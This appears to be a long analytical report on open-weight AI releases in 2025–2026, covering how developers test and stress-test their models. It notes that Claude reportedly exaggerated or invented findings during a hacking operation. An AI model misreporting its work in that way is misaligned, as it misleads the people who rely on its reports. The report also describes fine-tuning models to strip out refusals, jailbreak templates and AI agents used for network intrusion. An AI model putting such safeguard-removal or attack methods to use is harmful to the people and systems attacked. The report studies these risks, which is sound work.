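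METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's table lists eight as adopted, perhaps because it leaves out one that METR considered only partly met. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions for getting stronger performance from the model but only two of the six for additional tests.

METR marked six recommendations as urgent, several of which concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR had noted that o3, which it describes as close to OpenAI's High threshold, beat human experts on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA, so this one test might decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI replaced a version of the test that had overstated models' scores and reran every model. It also added training data that resembled the test, as METR had asked. Because gpt-oss still did worse than the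 experts after this training, its failure is more convincing.

METR also wanted OpenAI to show how scores changed when the model used more computing power during the test, describe the attacker it had assumed, and distinguish tasks the model refused from tasks it could not do. METR counts all three recommendations as implemented, although OpenAI showed the effect of more computing power for only one test. METR points out that the assumed attacker excludes some plausible cases. For example, a biology start-up with more resources than that attacker might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own work and publish the result, unintentionally making the model more dangerous.

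### The unpublished thresholds

The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it decides the rating through a "holistic process" based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the numbers, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. METR counts the request as partly addressed because OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA.

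Pre-registration means fixing a criterion before seeing the result, so that nobody can change it afterwards. It reassures outsiders only if they can check the criterion. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. It accepts that this is awkward when new tests appear, and suggests as a compromise that developers update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

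OpenAI has a reasonable case for not letting a number decide everything, since a model could score well on written questions and still be of little use in a laboratory. That is a reason to limit the weight given to the number, but it doesn't justify keeping the number secret.

Without the threshold, outsiders have to rely on the comparison with o3. That comparison is sound if OpenAI was right to rate o3 below High, but readers cannot tell how far below the threshold o3 was. Measurement errors of a few points would hardly matter if the gap was 20 points, but could cause gpt-oss to be misclassified if it was only two.

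### Rivals that OpenAI did not fine-tune

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do, but it based this claim on a comparison with rival models it had not fine-tuned.

As an invented example, suppose gpt-oss scores 45 on a test before fine-tuning and 55 afterwards, while an unaltered rival scores 53. OpenAI would report a two-point lead. But an attacker could fine-tune the rival too, and if that raised its score to 60, gpt-oss would be five points behind and would give the attacker no advantage on this test. If fine-tuning made the rival worse, the attacker would use the original. The comparison can therefore overstate gpt-oss's lead but not understate it, provided OpenAI got as much out of its own model as an attacker would.

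Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss, so they were more confident that a rival model that still scored higher really was more capable. This bias makes OpenAI's finding about marginal risk more cautious.

The same bias also means that absolute risk may be higher than the study suggests. In the example, the public already has a model that can reach 60, but nobody has measured it. OpenAI's study does not rule out that someone could have fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking to be more dangerous than o3. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model, which is reasonable, and it had no duty to test its competitors' products. But the finding that a model is hardly more dangerous than those already available is much less reassuring if nobody knows how dangerous those are.

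### Small steps across a threshold

Marginal tests allow danger to rise gradually, even with a strict limit on each release. In a hypothetical case, a score of 70 on a 100-question test means that a model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. Every developer agrees to publish a model only if it scores at most five points above the best open model, which scores 54 at the start.

| Release | Best open score before | New score | Gain | Marginal test | Above 70? |
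|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 58 | 4 | Pass | No |
| Second | 58 | 61 | 3 | Pass | No |
| Third | 61 | 65 | 4 | Pass | No |
| Fourth | 65 | 69 | 4 | Pass | No |
| Fifth | 69 | 72 | 3 | Pass | Yes |

No developer has broken the rule, but the public now has a model that crosses the line. If one company had gone straight from 54 to 72, it would have failed the test by 13 points. But a company that had the 72-point model ready at the third release could have passed the test by waiting for a rival to publish the fourth.

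Noise makes the problem worse because, with margins of error as wide as those in some of OpenAI's tests, a developer could honestly report with each release that its model was not measurably better than the last.

OpenAI guarded against such a series, which Wallace and colleagues warn about, by also asking whether gpt-oss was below an absolute threshold, High. That check works only if the developer keeps the threshold fixed and still applies it when competitors' models are close to it. Outsiders can repeat much of the marginal comparison, because anyone can download the rival models and many of the tests are public. To repeat the comparison with High, they would also need to know the threshold.

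### Two experiments with training data

If developers could permanently keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, they would have less need to predict what attackers might do with it. OpenAI tried this by cutting several biology datasets roughly in half, but found no clear effect. In the same month, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering the training data can make an open model resist tampering. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, which builds open models for research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

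They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. In the main phase, the filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the total. In the final phase, one version of the filter did the same, while a milder version sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. The classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

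O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with public questions on weapons-related biology. They first removed questions that a model could answer by guesswork, after finding that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original four-choice test. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

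The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier defences, added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the best existing defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

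The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the apparent contradiction between their results. O'Brien and colleagues removed the flagged documents, while OpenAI's comparison concerned datasets it had reduced by half. Their models differed only in the filtering, but gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways too. They also tested small models' recall of certain facts, whereas OpenAI tested a much larger model that could reach some answers by reasoning.

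The tests also differed in the scale of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI assumed a budget of at least $1 million. A determined attacker could afford far more training than O'Brien and colleagues used, though retraining a larger model would also cost more.

Filtered models still answered well when the researchers included a passage containing the relevant dangerous information with a question. A second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. OpenAI's simulated attacker did something very similar by training gpt-oss to search the web, so stronger filtering might not have changed the biology results much.

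O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if a person could run the same search and read the result. This seems right for a single fact but is less reassuring when a novice finds ten technical papers and needs help understanding why their methods disagree.

This work supports removing dangerous documents from training data as one layer of defence. Researchers would need to repeat it on a large reasoning model, with a well-funded attacker, before a developer could rely on this method to release a model that would otherwise be rated High.

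### How long the comparison with o3 held

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little has become easier to defend, because anyone can now download a stronger open model. Its finding that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3 still applies to gpt-oss, unless people find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. But that finding soon stopped being a guide to what open models in general could do.

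Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and o3 scored 147.3. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2, and Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6. The margins of error are several points wide, so K2.5, released less than six months after gpt-oss, was about level with o3. The index measures general ability, so a model could match o3 on it and still be worse at biology. But a developer releasing a model like K2.6 could no longer assume that it was weaker than o3.

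OpenAI also had a more capable system than o3 when gpt-oss came out, ChatGPT agent, which it had been treating as High capability in biology since July 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. With that lag, an open model with general ability similar to ChatGPT agent's would have arrived between November 2025 and March 2026. This projection is rough because ChatGPT agent was a product with its own tools and the lag may differ in biology.

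AISI also found that the best models had begun to outperform experts with PhDs at laboratory troubleshooting, the skill gpt-oss was weak at. AISI used its own tests and included closed models, so its finding does not contradict OpenAI's. But it suggests that a later open model might not have the same weakness.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones have varied with the method and the subject. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, with a capability gap about as wide as the one between o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure based on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open models.

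Government testers have found somewhat longer lags for individual models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. It rates GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On CAISI's own private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train it on the answers, so comparisons that use only public tests may understate the gap.

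| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| AISI | December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |

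None of these figures shows open models matching closed ones, and across them the gap doesn't steadily narrow or widen. They do suggest that when only closed models can do something, a downloadable model will usually be able to do it in well under a year.

### Open models and hacking in 2026

Tests of open models' hacking ability in 2026 look quite different from OpenAI's in August 2025, when gpt-oss failed on even small simulated networks.

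AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

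AISI values the lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else gets similar tools without the safeguards. It did not claim that the gap would keep narrowing. Its figures came before any open model had matched the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the strongest open model.

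Cost has also changed. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. At that price, the 367 attempts per challenge that OpenAI estimated for gpt-oss would cost about $103. Harder tasks would cost more, but an attacker working in private would have little reason to stop after a few failures.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, went further, completing all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI tested it together shortly before its weights came out and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights.

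Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models. It reached step 17 on average, while they reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control, whereas the leading models did in about 20. The simulated network also had no defenders and was built with a way through, so Kimi K3's results do not clearly reach OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity.

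Another result is closer to the danger that Wallace and colleagues saw in attackers who study software on their own machines. Browser developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so attackers can work out the flaw from the code. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 did not have to discover the flaws itself, but users could not yet install the update that fixed them.

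These tests show that within a year, the reassurance about hacking no longer held for open models. They may also understate what the models can do, because AISI made no special effort to draw out their abilities and CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed.

### Which developers have adopted the test

Thinking Machines has come closer to repeating OpenAI's exercise than any other developer except Meta, which published its own safety documentation for Muse Spark Open, a model it released in 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

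In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines describes fine-tuning copies of Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks. The company found that the altered models gave no help beyond what existing open models provide, and it credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of testing. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, and one of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in the same areas.

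The company's test reproduces the first half of OpenAI's method. The company reports removing refusals, but not training the models to become better at biology or hacking, which was the more demanding half. Its post gives no scores and doesn't name the models used for comparison, so readers cannot check its conclusion. The company did consider whether a model that scored no higher on tests might still make harm easier by being simple to customise, a question OpenAI had listed as a gap in its own study.

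Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on marginal risk, reasoning that people could already download models as strong as Inkling or stronger. That is probably true, and the developer of the fifth model in the invented series could have made the same argument. The company acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and promises a fuller framework that will include conditions for stopping.

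The developers of the strongest open models have published less. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models it was compared with, but the test did not check whether the answers were correct. OpenAI's paper gives more information about the worst uses of gpt-oss than CAISI's report gives about those of GLM-5.2, a considerably more capable model.

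## Other developers, scientists and governments in 2025

Meta became more cautious in 2025 and OpenAI more open, but few others followed either company. Elon Musk's xAI released the weights of an old model on stricter terms than before. Google and Anthropic kept their existing policies. In China, Moonshot released the weights of its main model, while Alibaba continued to withhold those of its largest. The best-known scientists did not change their minds about releasing weights, although Hinton and Bengio signed a demand that covered much more than weights. The US government began to promote open weights, which it had previously only tolerated, and the European Union's rules on them took effect.

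### xAI and the one-year delay

xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 on 23 August 2025, eighteen days after OpenAI released gpt-oss. The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025) quotes Musk's post on X, which called it "our best model last year" and promised to open Grok 3 "in about 6 months". xAI had launched Grok 3 in February 2025, so each model would be about a year old when its weights came out. The company had not published Grok 3 by the end of 2025. The promised date fell in February 2026, and it is unclear whether xAI met it.

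Musk called the release open source, but xAI released much less than the term implies. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*, the company provided the weights of the finished chat model but not the training code, any information about the data, or the weights of the base model (the version before it is trained to follow instructions). Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* describes the licence as restrictive and non-commercial. Tim Kellogg, an engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, found "some anti-competitive terms" in it. xAI had released Grok-1 in March 2024 under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI later chose for gpt-oss.

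Musk gave no reason in the post. A company that waits a year before releasing a model's weights loses few sales, and the release adds little risk if other developers have already published something better. Better open models were already available in this case. Beebom named the Chinese models Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leading open models at the time.

But delaying a model's release does not test whether it is safe. If Grok 3 had been able to teach a novice to make a biological weapon in February 2025, it could still do so in February 2026. Waiting would help only if defences had improved in the meantime, or if rivals had already released equally dangerous models, which would not be reassuring.

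### Google's two families of models

In 2025 Google continued to publish small models called Gemma, as it had since February 2024, and to keep its larger Gemini models closed. In March it released Gemma 3, whose largest version had 27 billion weights and ran on a single chip. That month it also introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which customers could use only through Google's services. OpenAI adopted much the same arrangement in August with gpt-oss and GPT-5, and Siegler expected Meta to do so too.

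Google said it based the amount of testing on a model's abilities. Because Gemma 3 was better at science than earlier versions, the company tested whether people could misuse it to make harmful substances, and reported a low risk. It did not publish a score above which it would have withheld the weights.

Google's policy of releasing the weights of its small models makes it easier to be consistent, because Google never has to explain why it closed a model that people expected to download. But a small model in 2027 may be able to do what only a large one could in 2025, and the policy would then no longer guarantee that the models Google releases are safe.

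### Amodei's "red herring"

Anthropic did not publish the weights of any Claude model in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed open models in a Big Technology Podcast interview released on 30 July, the same day as Zuckerberg's letter on superintelligence. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked him whether Anthropic's customers could replace Claude with an open model if open models became good enough (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

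Amodei thought that business people were applying the idea of open source from the last generation of technology to AI. Programmers can read open-source software and build on each other's improvements, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way, so open models lack many of the benefits of open-source software. When a rival released a model, he said, he asked whether it was better than Anthropic's at the things that mattered, not whether it was open. He thought the openness of DeepSeek's model had made no difference.

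Amodei added that customers still have to pay somebody to run a large model and make it fast, and that Anthropic increasingly offered the things people wanted weights for, such as fine-tuning, through cloud services. He concluded, "I think open source is actually a red herring." When Kantrowitz began to object that an open model was free and cheap to run, Amodei replied that it was not free.

Fortune (2025) reported this as a claim that language models are too opaque for open-source development to exist at all. In the transcript, he says only that the benefits do not work in quite the same way. He also doesn't mention weapons, crime or lost control in this answer, so the phrase is a poor summary of why Anthropic keeps its models closed.

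Amodei's argument is half right about competition. Somebody does have to pay for the chips. But when the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the model, and a customer who dislikes one supplier's price can take the same model to another. Only Anthropic and the partners it chooses can sell Claude. Fine-tuning on a cloud service also doesn't help a bank that will not let customer data leave its own machines. Amodei's test works well for a company whose model is clearly the best at a job. When an open model is nearly as good and costs a small fraction as much, its openness has a lot to do with its low price.

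Zuckerberg told investors on the same day that releasing very large models might mainly help Meta's competitors. He and Amodei both thought that few people could run such models. Zuckerberg took this as a reason to withhold the weights from those few, while Amodei concluded that he didn't need to worry about other companies' weights.

Amodei makes the familiar safety argument that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are released, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). That did not amount to asking for a ban, and in July 2026 he said he had "never advocated" one, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

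Anthropic's own safety policy had also made it harder to publish weights. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore applied stricter protections, including measures to stop criminals from stealing the weights, and publishing the weights would defeat those measures.

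### Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, began 2025 with its main model closed. In July it released the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, under a slightly modified MIT licence that asks only the largest commercial users to display the model's name. Outside observers thought Moonshot was trying to win back users it had lost to DeepSeek. Moonshot moved furthest towards open release that year of all the developers discussed here, because it released the weights of its flagship model, which OpenAI did not do.

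Alibaba published most of its Qwen 3 models in April under Apache 2.0. In September it launched Qwen3-Max, which had more than a trillion weights, and offered it only through its own services. This continued an existing policy, as Alibaba had also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max to itself in January. Some people took the Qwen3-Max decision as a sign that Chinese companies would close their best models once they had caught up, but Alibaba was further behind when it withheld Qwen2.5-Max. The motive was probably commercial, since Alibaba sells cloud computing and did not present Qwen3-Max as too dangerous to release.

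DeepSeek kept publishing its best models, including V3.1 in August. In September, its researchers also discussed the dangers of doing so in a peer-reviewed Nature paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They said they published small models trained on R1's outputs to give more people access to powerful AI while using less energy. They rated R1's own safety as moderate overall, about level with GPT-4o, but their detailed results show a large weakness that this rating hides.

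### What DeepSeek's safety tests found

The researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of unsafe content, from discrimination to cybercrime, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They then combined questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. A version of GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges more than 95 per cent of the time.

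| Model | Unsafe replies to plain questions (%) | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |

R1 gave unsafe replies to plain questions about as often as GPT-4o. When jailbroken, it did so about six times out of seven, far more often than V3, which DeepSeek had built from the same base model.

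DeepSeek's filter first checks the user's question against a list of sensitive words. If it finds one, it sends the conversation and a set of safety rules to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the reply. The filter cut the share of unsafe replies to jailbreaks to 4.3 per cent, mostly because the service refused 87.3 per cent of the jailbreaks.

The filter runs on DeepSeek's servers and isn't part of the weights. DeepSeek published the instructions it gives V3 and advised companies that use R1 to set up something similar. A responsible company can do that, but someone who wants unsafe answers will leave the filter out. The relevant figure in the table for that person is 85.9, because 4.3 applies to a service they don't need to use.

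The table makes R1 look somewhat worse against its rivals than it should, because the scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reflect whatever filters those companies use. Without the filters, the gap might be smaller. But the comparison does match how people use the models in practice, since nobody can download o1 and remove its filters.

These tests measured whether R1 would say objectionable things, not how much it could help someone make a weapon. The team named fine-tuning as a risk but reported no attempt to fine-tune R1 for harm. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for gpt-oss the month before. The R1 findings came too late to influence the release. The team collected some of its comparison scores in April, three months after publishing the weights, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that people had downloaded R1 10.9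 million times by the time the Nature article came out.

### LeCun's charge against Anthropic

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer systems. *Agentic espionage*, a newsletter from Artificial Ignorance, summarises Anthropic's claims that the group went after about 30 targets worldwide and that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and extracting data. Anthropic said people stepped in at four to six important decisions.

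Chris Murphy, a US senator, responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy on X that he was being played. According to The Decoder, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into passing rules that would shut out open-source competitors. LeCun was alleging regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

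Anthropic seems not to have answered LeCun directly. In October, Amodei had replied to Sacks that SB 53, the Californian safety law Anthropic supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups, but a weaker one to LeCun, because large companies such as Meta and Alibaba also publish weights. However, SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices and does not forbid open release.

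LeCun had some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic sells closed models, and it had admitted in 2024 that it was not impartial about open ones. Security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check its account. Anthropic also reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or invented findings during the operation, so the "80 to 90 per cent" figure may make Claude's work sound more impressive than it was.

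But the hackers used a closed model, so the incident is an odd choice for a campaign against open weights. It shows that a developer's control does not prevent serious misuse, though control did let Anthropic notice the activity and ban the accounts. DeepSeek could not have done that if the group had run R1 on its own machines. OpenAI had made the same argument to NTIA in 2024, citing its own case of state-backed hackers. Anthropic recommended using AI for defence, sharing information and improving safeguards, and did not recommend restricting open models. The call for regulation came from Murphy, who did not single out open models either.

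Artificial Ignorance noted that a Chinese group had apparently preferred an American closed model to the Chinese open models it could have used privately, which suggests that the closed model was better or more reliable for the job. If so, open models were adding little to the danger from such groups in late 2025. That would have supported LeCun's opposition to restrictions at the time, but only while open models stayed behind. By the summer of 2026, those models had become much better at hacking.

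LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. TechCentral.ie reports that he wanted to concentrate on work Meta had no room for, so his departure was not simply a protest against closed models. For years he had wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and Meta was putting its money into language models. Still, Meta lost its most prominent defender of open release while it was developing a flagship model it might not release openly. LeCun's own view stayed the same, and in 2026 he said that being closed was a fundamental flaw of American AI models.

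### Ng, Bengio and Hinton

Andrew Ng's case for open models came to rest more on national competition in 2025. In 2024 he had mainly argued that governments should regulate applications. After R1 came out in January 2025, he warned that if the United States kept obstructing open source, China would dominate that part of the industry. By July he thought China had a path to overtake the United States in AI, partly because its companies published so many models and learned from each other's. Lehane made a similar argument on behalf of OpenAI but, unlike Ng, made an exception for the company's best models.

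The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, appeared nine days after R1. About a hundred experts wrote it for a group of governments, and it judged releases by marginal risk, as NTIA had. Because it was a collective document, it is weaker evidence of his own opinion than his July 2024 essay, in which he accepted current releases but objected to publishing systems at or above human level. Nothing he did in 2025 suggests that he had abandoned that position.

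Hinton continued to oppose the release of large models. In interviews he compared the weights to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs. The physics is in textbooks, but most governments cannot build a bomb because they cannot get the material. He argued that the cost of training similarly keeps large models out of most people's hands, and that a company removes that obstacle when it publishes the weights. The comparison is apt for the cost of training but less so for the harm, because someone with a model's weights and a plan for a virus still has to make the virus.

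In October 2025, both men signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement doesn't mention weights, but the prohibition would stop a developer from building superintelligence even for its own use.

This was a change of emphasis for Hinton. In February 2024 he had given up on slowing AI research and asked regulators to stop open release instead. In 2025 he also asked for a halt to the most ambitious research, though he may not have thought a prohibition likely.

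### The US government encourages release

At the start of 2025, the US government's advice was still to monitor open models and not restrict them yet, as NTIA had recommended. Even the Biden administration's last major AI export rule, issued that January, exempted published weights while controlling those of advanced closed models. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule.

On 23 July the White House went further and published an AI Action Plan with a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, gives the reasons. Start-ups can use open models without depending on a supplier, businesses and government departments can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The administration also thought open models might become world standards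 in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value", and it wanted America to have leading ones "founded on American values".

Its recommendations were milder than its language. They were to:

- help start-ups and academics buy computing power for short periods, through a market like those for other commodities, so that they would not have to sign long contracts with cloud companies;
- give researchers more access to private companies' computing, models and data through an existing national programme, and put that programme on a permanent footing;
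- publish a new plan for federal AI research;
- have NTIA bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

The plan stated that the decision to publish a model was "fundamentally up to the developer". It did not offer money for publishing or ask any company to do so. Meta could therefore become more cautious a week later without defying the government, and OpenAI could describe gpt-oss as a contribution to American leadership.

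NTIA's role changed the most. In 2024 the agency proposed collecting evidence of danger from open models and deciding in advance what would count as a warning. The new plan's section on open weights gave it the job of getting more businesses to use open models. Other sections called for the government to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, but the administration no longer treated open weights as a separate problem to watch.

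Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the support for open models a surprise. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), this was because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. Worry about China could justify keeping American models closed, if Chinese companies mainly copied them, or releasing them, if Chinese companies were already publishing good models of their own and America needed an alternative. R1 had made the second view much easier to hold. The plan also told the government to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, linked this instruction to the growing popularity of those models.

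### Europe's exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The Act partly exempts open models. Under *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, and let people use, change and distribute the model freely.

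The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train them.

The Commission's guidelines interpret "free and open-source" fairly strictly. According to Digital4Planet's summary, the developer may not charge for access, and a licence for non-commercial use only doesn't qualify. Grok 2.5 would not qualify, based on Beebom's description of its licence. The guidelines also rule out licences that impose special terms above a certain number of users, so Meta's 700-million-user clause would probably disqualify Llama.

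A developer loses the exemption altogether if its model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security, whether or not it publishes the weights. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model may fall into this class if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or if it meets other criteria in the Act.

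A common rule of thumb gives the approximate number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × (weights used per token) × (training tokens)

Applied to three open models, with their developers' figures, it gives a surprising result.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
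| DeepSeek-V3, with the same base model as R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |

Llama 3.1 used nearly four times the threshold amount of training compute. V3 used about a third of it, and the extra training that turned its base model into R1 would not have brought the total close to the threshold. R1 and Kimi K2 were better models than Llama 3.1 but took far less compute to train, because they used only a small part of their weights for each token. The Commission can still class a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. If it relied on training compute alone, the strictest duties would have applied to Llama 3.1, the weakest of the three models.

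### Meta refuses the code

To help companies comply, independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission received on 10 July 2025. Meta announced eight days later that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He complained that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

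The other companies' choices do not suggest that Meta refused because the code suited closed developers better than open-weight ones. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that Mistral, which publishes many of its models, and OpenAI had both said they would sign. Google and Anthropic also signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Kaplan's objections were to European regulation in general. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but it would have to find its own way of showing that it did.

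The refusal also complicates the safety explanation for Zuckerberg's letter, which he published twelve days later. Meta was telling the public that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns while declining to commit to an outside set of safety practices. A company can reasonably worry about dangerous models and still dislike a particular code, but Meta offered nothing comparable in its place.

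### A Chinese warning

The Chinese government's position was more mixed than its companies' releases suggest. On 15 September, two days before DeepSeek's article appeared in Nature, a standards body linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, updated its AI safety framework. The body warned that publishing foundation models would "widen their impact and complicate repairs" and make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, according to tech360.tv. It also pointed out that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product built on it.

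Much of this resembles what Hinton and Bengio have argued. But the framework was guidance, and Chinese companies kept publishing their models. By the autumn, an official Chinese body was warning about open models even though China had the best ones, while the American government was urging its own companies to catch up.

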